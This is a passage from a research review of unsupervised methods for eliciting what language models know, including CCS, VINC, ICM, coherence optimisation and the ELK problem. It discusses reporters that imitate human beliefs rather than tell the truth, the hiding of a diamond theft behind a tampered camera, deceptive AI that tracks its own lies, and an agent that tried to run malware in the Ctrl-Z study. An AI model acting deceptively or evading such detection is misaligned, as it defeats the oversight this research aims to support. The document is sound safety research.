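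The CCS author gave this less weight. He regarded accuracy as more important than loss, and since the method needs no labels, researchers can include the questions they care about in the training data. Including them would make the probe more consistent on those questions, but the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues imply that a probe can be consistent on them and still give any set of answers.

### When the contrast pairs change

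If the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy, other kinds of pairs might give very different results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on plain statements about science and companies, paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

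*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that CCS probes consistently reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, depending on the run. Accuracy cannot fall below 50% when labels decide which group counts as true. Nobody had added a competing feature to these data, so the result is an ordinary case of a probe reaching a low loss without finding truth. The probes may have found another feature or simply fitted the training pairs, as a linear probe can when the activations have more dimensions than there are texts.

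Training probes with labels did not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained six supervised probes on statements without negation and tested them on negated ones, and five did worse than chance. Adding some negated statements to the training data still gave poor results. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe can learn a property that coincides with truth on its training data, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. The scores of a supervised ceiling can therefore also come from the wrong feature.

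They add that the outputs of a CCS probe are not the model's degrees of belief, even if the probe has found truth. For a statement the model is 60% confident in, outputs of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would match the model's confidence but have a loss of 0.16, whereas outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, whatever the model's confidence.

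Burns and colleagues trained on sets with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs can also fail when these numbers are unequal. Normalisation may be one reason. Suppose activations encode true statements as +1 and false ones as −1. If half the correct answers are "yes", normalisation does not change these values, and the difference within each pair is +2 or −2, which gives a variance of 4.

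If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", most "Yes" texts are true and most "No" texts are false, so subtracting the averages removes much of the signal. The differences become 0.4 for questions whose answer is "yes" and −3.6 for the others, and the variance falls to 1.44. A rival feature with a variance of 2 would rank below truth in the balanced data but above it here. Balancing the data requires knowing what proportion of the correct answers are "yes", which may also be unknown for questions that nobody can answer.

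## Newer elicitation methods and their results on harder data

Features other than truth can also reverse within a contrast pair and give a low consistency loss, so finding truth requires a further inductive bias. Since 2023, researchers have tried adding different biases by changing the normalisation, imposing conditions that truth should meet, training on easy questions with known answers, and using the language model itself to score whole sets of answers.

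### Normalising within clusters

CCS normalises all the contrast pairs together. In 2024 Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation, which groups the pairs by their activations and then normalises each group separately.

In the earlier example with "Banana" and "Shed", normalising all the pairs together left the added word with a larger variance than the correct answer. If clustering separates the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs, subtracting each group's average difference removes the added word completely, and the correct answer then has the largest variance.

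This partly answers Shah's doubt that normalisation could remove the "Banana" exclusive-or without also removing truth. Within the "Banana" group, the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer word is just the answer word, which normalisation removes. Normalisation preserves truth if the group contains some questions whose correct answer is "yes" and some whose correct answer is "no", but would remove it if every correct answer were "yes". The method therefore assumes that clusters form around the distracting feature and that each contains questions of both kinds.

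In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried cluster normalisation on school maths problems whose prompts mentioned a professor's answer. It did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA. The professor's answer was a different number for each problem, so the prompts had no shared word like "Banana" for clusters to form around, which may be why the method failed. They tested it on only this one planted feature.

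### Paraphrases, and models with known errors

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a method called VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance). VINC looks for a direction whose scores vary widely across texts, take opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair, and stay the same when a text is paraphrased. PCA on the differences already favours the first two properties, so invariance to paraphrase is the new bias. All three conditions are quadratic in the direction, so linear algebra gives the best direction without a random starting point. A version called VINC-S can also use labels.

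In the experiment with Alice's opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting that her word matched the answer word. If some paraphrases replaced "positive" with "good", that probe's scores would change and VINC would penalise it. But a direction that represents what Alice believes would give the same scores under any paraphrase, as would a direction that represents truth. Invariance therefore excludes features tied to the wording, but not features that represent other people's opinions.

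Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so that researchers would know when the output was wrong. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually still tracked the correct answer when the output contained these errors. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

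This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain the correct answer even when its output is wrong. But the best probe learned from correct labels, so this result does not show that an unsupervised loss would select truth. Fine-tuning had also taught each model to answer the same kinds of question correctly when "Bob" was absent, which favored keeping the correct answer available. Training may not have favored this in a model that picked up a common misconception from its training data.

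### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with the language model's own predictions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), starts from a pretrained model, which is trained only to predict text. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The model predicts each label from a prompt containing the other examples and their labels, which is called few-shot prompting.

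For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

A second term, I(D), counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, for example, and response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. ICM tries to maximise

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

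where α sets the balance between the two terms.

Unlike the CCS loss, mutual predictability depends on how well the answers to some questions predict the answers to others. If the labels for 600 questions are arbitrary and the model gives each one a probability of ½, P(D) is 600 × ln ½ ≈ −416. If the labels follow a concept that the model recognises and it gives each one a probability of 0.9, P(D) is about −63.

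ICM can also tell "true" from "false" without labels, which CCS cannot. Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing statements. In the first pair, one statement says that lying is more harmless than honesty and the other says the reverse. The second pair does the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Consistency leaves four labellings. Two of them favour honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other, so their labels predict each other poorly. Of the remaining two, the model assigns a higher probability to the one that favours honesty in both pairs, because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

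Labelling every statement "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, but the consistency term penalises it. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. Mutual predictability does exclude arbitrary labels, but neither term rules out an unintended concept that the model can recognise from examples. For example, labels that always favoured the longer response could be both consistent and predictable.

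### How the search works

Finding the best labelling among all possible ones is infeasible, so ICM uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a dead end. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones are about 100 times as likely to come up.
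2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. Repair contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the result if U(D) rises. If U(D) changes by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability exp(Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly. A change that lowers the score by 1 has a 90% chance of being accepted at first and about a 46% chance after 1,000 steps.

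The separate repair step is necessary because a set of labels can score well despite containing contradictions. With α = 50, the usual starting value, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds about 2.2 to the score, enough to outweigh a contradictory pair. Starting with random labels for every example, or with the model's zero-shot answers, often trapped the search in a poor solution. But starting with eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy, because later steps could correct them.

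### Results up to a Claude assistant

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with the openly available Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. In GSM8K the task is to judge solutions to school maths problems, in TruthfulQA to judge answers that may reflect misconceptions, and in Alpaca to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The fourth task is to pick which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives test accuracy (%) for models trained on each source of labels, and for CCS.

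| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| One human annotation per example | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| CCS probe (no labels) | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human annotations on Alpaca. It also exceeded human accuracy on the gender task, where the five people the team hired were right only about 60% of the time. The comparison with CCS is less fair, because CCS trains a linear probe, while ICM's labels can train the whole model.

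Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model. They designed a test to show this failure, in which an imagined user prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but the prompt asks only which of two poems is better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentions of the sun.

Removing the consistency term made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed to giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability and see consistency as protection against such collapses.

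They also used ICM to help train an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Since thousands of long examples do not fit into one prompt, they divided the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, relabelled that part, and repeated. They used the resulting labels for 5,000 pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trained the assistant with reinforcement learning to earn high scores. The assistant did about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

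A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, so their similar scores don't show that people would rate them equally. In a more direct comparison, where both Sonnet reward models learned from 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels did better. Wen and colleagues also expect to need people to state the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended. They cannot rule out that Llama saw some of the public test data in pretraining, but they are less worried about this because its zero-shot accuracy was near chance.

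### Simpler methods that do about as well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, examines which parts of ICM matter. Their simplest alternative puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. Across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, this recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of the result with correct labels. Since the random labels contained no information about the answers, the examples evidently helped by showing the model what the task was.

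Random labels were not always enough. On GSM8K, they reached about 61%, compared with about 68% for correct labels. Bootstrapping narrows such gaps by having the model label some examples, then using those labels in the prompt for the next batch. Combined with a rule that removes contradictions after each round, it recovered 83–100% of the gap in prompting. In fine-tuning, the same combination recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

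The simple methods do not calculate mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may raise it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones. Shrivastava and colleagues also built a probe based on mutual predictability and found that it did about as well as CCS. ICM's large lead over CCS in the table may therefore come more from using the whole model than from a better criterion for truth.

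They also raise a concern about TruthfulQA. They say the consistency rule that Wen and colleagues used there relied on the correct labels, because two answers to a question had to receive the same label if both were true or both were false. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule gives all four the same label. A model that knows London is a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it. The 90.9% in the table may therefore be too high.

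Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the two datasets they tried, even with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. They point out that stopping at the peak would be unfair, since a user without labels would not know when it occurs. ICM is also slow, because checking a new label requires a prediction for every example labelled so far. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least 1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n²/2 predictions, or about 33,000 for 256 examples.

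Correct labels regain their advantage when there are more of them. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. The researchers suggest that the larger runs teach the model something new, which no method of eliciting existing knowledge can do. They did not test ICM at this scale.

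### Coherence as a regulariser

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a prior, usually a pretrained model:

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(aₙ | question n, answers a₁ to aₙ₋₁).

The value −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using that model, so coherent answers are ones the model can compress well.

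Their example has two questions, about sauces for burgers and for fries. The model gives a probability of 30% to mayonnaise for both, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. If each question is considered separately, mustard (35%) beats mayonnaise (30%) on burgers, and ketchup beats mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise for both is the most coherent joint answer, scoring log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

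Debate between two copies of a model is an exact case of a procedure for increasing coherence, and bootstrapping approximates that procedure. ICM optimises a close variant of coherence that conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

The theory treats low coherence as a penalty. Suppose the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions are available. A learner then picks the set of answers that maximises

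accuracy on the N questions − √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

Such a penalty is called a regulariser, since it discourages a learner from fitting the labelled examples with an arbitrary rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's accuracy on all questions is then at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. If the correct answers take 100 bits to write down, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80%. If they take 1,000 bits, it is about 37%. Success depends on whether the prior makes the correct answers easy to compress.

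Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among priors, the one closest to the distribution that generates the data gives the best value of a certain lower bound on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice. Several assumptions limit what follows for ICM and its relatives:

- The order of the questions must not affect the joint probability. This holds for exact Bayesian inference but only approximately for prompts and fine-tuning, and Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the error.
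- The guarantees require labelled examples. That maximising coherence alone can achieve the same thing, because the prior already reflects earlier training data, is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument.
- The result about the best prior concerns very unlucky outcomes. Qiu and colleagues caution that a method can be optimal in this sense and still lose to another method in typical cases.
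- Accuracy means agreement with the distribution that generates the data. If that distribution consists of what people write, the theory favours common misconceptions wherever people share them.

The definition of coherence also suggests how a method could choose the wrong concept. Suppose a model infers from the labels which concept they follow, then applies that concept to each question. If the prompt makes one concept 100 times less likely than another, choosing the unlikely one loses log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in total. But if the model can predict the unlikely concept's labels with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.90, it gains 0.078 bits per question, or about 47 bits over 600 questions. On a large dataset, the method would choose the concept that the model applies most confidently, even if the prompt specifies the other one.

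The experiments that accompany the theory are preliminary. In one, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to the other problems as context. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best setting, and on new problems it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Basing every revision on the current answers had sometimes led to collapse, so the team drew half of the new answers from the original prompt. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers.

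### Choosing the more salient feature

Shrivastava and colleagues described their tests as idealised because about half of the training examples were true, no other feature was more salient than truth, and every question had an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on those tests, built datasets that lack each of these properties. They assumed that a researcher has unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one and a pretrained model. The model had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning.

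| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the probabilities of the two answer words | None |
| Random few-shot | Does the same after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | Does the same after examples that the model has labelled | None |
| CCS and PCA | Use one direction in the activations | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from statements about which number is larger | Easy task |
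| CCS with easy data | Combines the CCS loss on the hard task with a supervised loss on the easy one | Easy task |
| Ensembles | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None or easy task |

Canavan and colleagues also included a random probe as a floor and methods trained with correct labels as a ceiling. They read activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K, and used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised direction meant "true". A user without labels could do neither, so if anything these choices favour the unsupervised methods.

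In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. The team planted one irrelevant feature at a time. When a professor's answer in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in a random solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is the most salient of the three to the model, but they inferred this from the drops in accuracy and reported no separate measure of salience.

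These results extend the 2023 findings on planted features to prompting and to probes trained on easy labels. A second pair of datasets did not need planted features. LIAR contains political statements with one label for factual correctness and another, uncorrelated with the first, for left- or right-wing leaning. Every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, this was still true of every method except ensembles of principal components.

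The match with political leaning indicates that the methods had found a feature other than truth. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, but ignorance alone would produce answers that matched neither set of labels. The pattern would be expected if a confidently applied concept can outweigh the prompt, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

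Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The ensembles of principal components that had helped on LIAR did not help here.

### Unbalanced training data

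Normalisation removes part of the signal for truth when most correct answers are the same, and it should remove the whole signal if every training solution is wrong or every one is right. A person looking for rare misconduct by an AI system would face this problem, because most of their examples would be innocent.

On GSM8K, the results only partly fit this argument. CCS and PCA did at least as well when all training solutions were wrong as when half were, but clearly worse when all were right. The model's representation of correctness may vary more among wrong solutions than among right ones, which would leave some variation along the truth direction even after normalisation. This explanation is a guess, but the result with only wrong solutions shows that training on solutions that all have the same label does not always remove truth from the activations.

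Detecting malicious computer commands was harder. The examples came from Ctrl-Z, an earlier study in which an AI agent sometimes tried to download and run harmful software during an ordinary task. Each example was a sequence of ten commands. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. This probe had trained only on comparisons of numbers, but it detected malicious commands better than any method trained on the unbalanced set of commands. On the 8B model, the same probe scored 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

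Unsupervised methods already scored poorly on the balanced commands. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the same work, attributes this to salient features such as answer length. But the paper reports that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. It also reports that 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one step from a weaker model, while no malicious sequence does. A method could have used this difference, which is unrelated to malice, to separate the two groups, so even the higher scores may not measure recognition of harmful intent alone.

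### Questions without a correct answer

The third challenge mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct label, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and measured

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

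where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of the scores on maths and politics. If maths scores are +1 or −1 equally often and every opinion scores 0, the value is 1. If the opinions also score +1 or −1, it is ½. If every opinion scores 3, it falls to 0.18, because the method is mostly separating politics from maths.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If maths and opinions have the same average score, a value below 60% means that scores on opinions vary at least two thirds as much as scores on maths.

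The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the examples by the dataset they came from. Bootstrapped prompting classified the maths well but treated the opinions as factual claims, and classified all the politically liberal ones as correct. An ensemble of principal components weighted with easy labels was less accurate on the maths. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that a mix of school maths and political opinions is unlikely in practice, and that the sharp contrast between them probably caused the separation by dataset. Bootstrapping's overconfidence is more worrying because it does not depend on a method detecting that contrast.

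### Partial gains and untested methods

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that if the most salient feature was not truth, another of the 128 or 256 probes in an ensemble would represent truth. One version weighted the probes by consensus, adding each with a positive sign if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and a negative sign otherwise. This helps only if truth is what the probes have in common. If many of them respond to political leaning, the consensus may follow that instead.

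The other version used easy labels to set the weights. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task received e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. If one of 256 probes scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, that probe would still have only 18% of the total weight. With the professor's answers, the team also tried making every probe's scores equally variable so that no high-variance direction could dominate, but this lowered accuracy.

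Training a single probe on both the CCS loss and easy labels has a similar rationale, because the unlabelled data identify features that matter in the hard task and the easy labels exclude some of the wrong ones. Both approaches sometimes did better than earlier methods, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. Easy labels help only if the activations represent truth similarly on both tasks. Training on easy data does not work well when the hard data are different enough, according to a reply to a reader's question under the post by Shrivastava and colleagues.

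Canavan and colleagues did not test several methods that might do better. They did not run ICM, using bootstrapped prompting as a substitute that needs less compute. They also left out VINC-S, methods that fine-tune the model, weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels), and consistency conditions richer than those of CCS. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the labels with a rough classifier and then drawing a more balanced sample. But that classifier could itself follow a more salient feature, or give confident labels to questions that have no answer.

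## Why these biases are hard to trust when safety depends on them

People would most like to read a model's knowledge when they cannot check its answers, for example when an AI system proposes a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. An unsupervised method helps there only if its inductive biases lead it to what the model knows. The case against relying on those biases has five premises:

1. Features other than the model's knowledge satisfy the method's objective equally well.
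2. The prompt, the optimiser and the model decide which of these features the method finds.
3. No theory explains why those choices should favour knowledge.
4. The questions for which people most need the method have no labels, so it can fail without anyone noticing.
5. A bias that favours knowledge in today's models may not do so in later models, or in models trained differently.

These premises imply that a low loss and good scores on ordinary questions are not enough reason to rely on an unsupervised method, though they do not imply that such methods fail. There is a serious objection to each premise.

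### A rival that a model has reason to encode

Most of the alternatives to truth in the theorems about CCS are arbitrary sets of answers, which there is no reason to expect a language model to encode, and researchers deliberately added "Banana" and "Shed" to the prompts. A serious alternative would have to be a feature that a model encodes anyway, that reverses under negation, and that agrees with the truth wherever people can check.

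Human beliefs meet all three conditions. Knowing what a person would believe helps a model predict what people write, people who accept a statement usually reject its negation, and their beliefs are mostly right on questions they can answer.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this rival in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, before CCS existed. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. A network called the predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while a tampered camera goes on showing it. The predicted videos can look identical in both cases, but the predictor could hardly have produced the tampered one without representing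 the tampering somewhere.

The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal representation of the room and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

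| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a tampered camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label scenes like those in the top two rows, and the reporters have the same loss on these scenes. If the labels contain human mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

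Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalised this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In their model, an evaluator, which need not be a person, rewards an agent's answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They call an agent that always gives this best guess an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that earns the most reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training procedure that does not distinguish between agents with optimal training behaviour may still return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

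The theorem assumes indifference, so it would not apply to a procedure whose inductive bias favoured honest agents. As with the theorems about CCS, the outcome depends on inductive bias. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This excludes a further difficulty that worries Christiano and colleagues, which is that a predictor's concepts may have no short translation into human ones.

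CCS uses no human labels, but its consistency loss doesn't exclude the human simulator either. A person fooled by the camera would give consistent answers, saying that the diamond is there and denying that it is gone.

### Checking the candidates one by one

Burns agrees that a future language model trained on human text will probably represent what a human would say, and that CCS might find this feature instead of the model's own beliefs. He replies that a model will consistently represent only a few such truth-like features. Knowing whether a statement is true, or whether people think it is, helps predict a lot of text. Knowing what a specific person such as Bill Gates would think of it rarely helps unless the prompt mentions him.

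Researchers could then search for one truth-like feature, search again for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a complete list. Burns usually imagines that identifying the model's beliefs among these would take one to three more bits of information, or two to eight candidates. He thinks even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

He also proposes ways to supply those bits without labels. On a question that only a superhuman model can answer, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be far from 50%. This works if people recognize that they don't know the answer. In the vault example, people are confident but wrong because the video shows a diamond, so both features would be far from 50%.

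Burns has a different test for a feature that represents what a deceptive AI system would say. Such a system has to keep track of when it is lying, so its representations should be better than the honest feature's at predicting where the two features disagree. Farquhar and colleagues describe a rival feature that this test would probably miss, one that represents an agent almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. Because that agent is mistaken rather than lying, it has no lie to keep track of. They think a capable model might well represent such an agent, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong.

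Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list of truth-like features would be short, because it is useful for a model to represent many people's beliefs. Some features may appear only under particular prompts, so a list compiled with one prompt could omit the model's own knowledge. Nobody has counted the truth-like features in a capable model, and Roger's twenty accurate probes may all detect the same one.

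The number of candidates may matter less than whether any question people can check separates them. If each known answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten answers would single out one of 1,024. But if two candidates agree on every question people can check, as the direct translator and the human simulator do, no number of known answers will separate them. Burns's proposal therefore needs a test that works on questions people can't check, and the test based on human uncertainty covers only some of those.

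### Free choices in the method

The experiments on prompts and seeds leave little doubt that these choices affect which feature a probe finds. One could regard this as ordinary engineering, since researchers tune prompts and training settings for every machine-learning method, and some choices, such as the literal prompt for TruthfulQA, seem better than others.

But researchers needed the correct answers to see that. Farquhar and colleagues write that there is no robust argument that the prompt, optimiser or model will favour knowledge. Without labels, the obvious alternative is to keep the version whose answers look most plausible, but this introduces another bias. If the model's knowledge includes something that would surprise the researcher, a probe for the researcher's beliefs will look more plausible than a probe for the model's knowledge. Trying 200 combinations of prompt, layer and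 seed and keeping the most convincing one would then favour the human simulator, even if each combination on its own did not.

### Why a bias needs more support here than elsewhere

Mitchell showed that no learner can generalise without a bias, so it may seem unfair to criticise unsupervised methods for relying on one. People use image classifiers every day without a theory of why gradient descent finds good ones.

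People can rely on image classifiers without a theory of their inductive biases because they have tested the classifiers on held-out labels. Such a test measures whether the bias suits the task, at least for images of the same kind, and nobody has to understand why it does. For questions that nobody can answer, there are no labels to test against, so a theory would have to take their place, and none exists.

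One might argue that training tends to find honest reporters, because it tends to find simple solutions and answering honestly is simpler than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues examined several versions of this idea as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. The strategy has to work in every case the breaker can think of, however unlikely.

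#### Favouring simple reporters

A penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The translator only has to specify what a few human concepts correspond to inside the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world.

However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the human picture of the world, while the translator's grows as the predictor's picture diverges from the human one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents a room in terms of low-level physics. To count the people in the room, the translator may have to work through several layers of description, such as fields, atoms, molecules and rigid bodies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000 units to specify and each layer of translation takes 300. The translator is much simpler with one layer,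 but with four it takes 1,200 units, and the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example is not particularly realistic, but add that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation hard.

#### Favouring fast reporters

Speed seems a better criterion, because the simulator has to infer a conclusion from the video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But looking things up may also be slow in a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues mention one with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question might require reading many of them.

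Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computation more promising than the penalty on complexity, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage may grow as models do, but whether it is decisive depends on the training questions. If a person can easily reason through the questions, the simulator needs little computation. They could not rule out that a clever set of questions would make the simulator need too much.

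A refinement penalizes the reporter more the further it has to read into the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, but the translator can stop as soon as the diamond's fate is clear. The refinement can fail if a very competent thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or what will happen to the diamond will answer early that the diamond is safe, and it will be wrong if the theft goes ahead.

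#### Favouring consistent or variable reporters

Comparing answers across many scenes might expose the simulator. If two scenes are nearly the same except that tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only when people can see it would look suspicious. But training against such checks may just teach the reporter to pass them.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always a way to pass consistency checks with false answers, because otherwise the checks would determine the truth on their own. They think inductive biases, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before, are extremely important for choosing between consistent stories. They also call their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive, and think some check might still make honest answers take much less computation than false ones.

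Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. When two videos look the same but the diamond is gone in one, the simulator outputs "yes" both times, while the translator outputs "yes" once and "no" once. A bad reporter can imitate this variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 10%, the reporter outputs "no" for a random tenth of such scenes. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but contain no information about which diamonds are gone.

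These counterexamples show that each bias could select the wrong reporter, but not that it probably would. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

#### How simply a model represents truth

The outcome may depend on how simply networks represent truth, which nobody has established. One commenter on Burns's proposal observed that if a model represents truth as a single direction in its activations, then answering honestly is far simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report. Supervised training with a preference for simple solutions would then work too, so the simplicity of the representation matters more than whether a method uses labels.

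Burns expects capable models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, even for statements that no human can judge. He put the probability at about 75–80%, but most of that depends on a suitable prompt or a change in training to bring this about. The commenter thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than working out which answer minimises the loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. These odds are a good reason to do the research, but a one-in-four chance of resting on a false assumption is high for a safeguard that nobody can test.

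### How a failure can go unnoticed

Canavan and colleagues call this danger silent failure. In their example, a developer uses unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. By assumption, nobody has labelled examples of such behaviour, so a method that cannot detect it may seem to work until the consequences appear.

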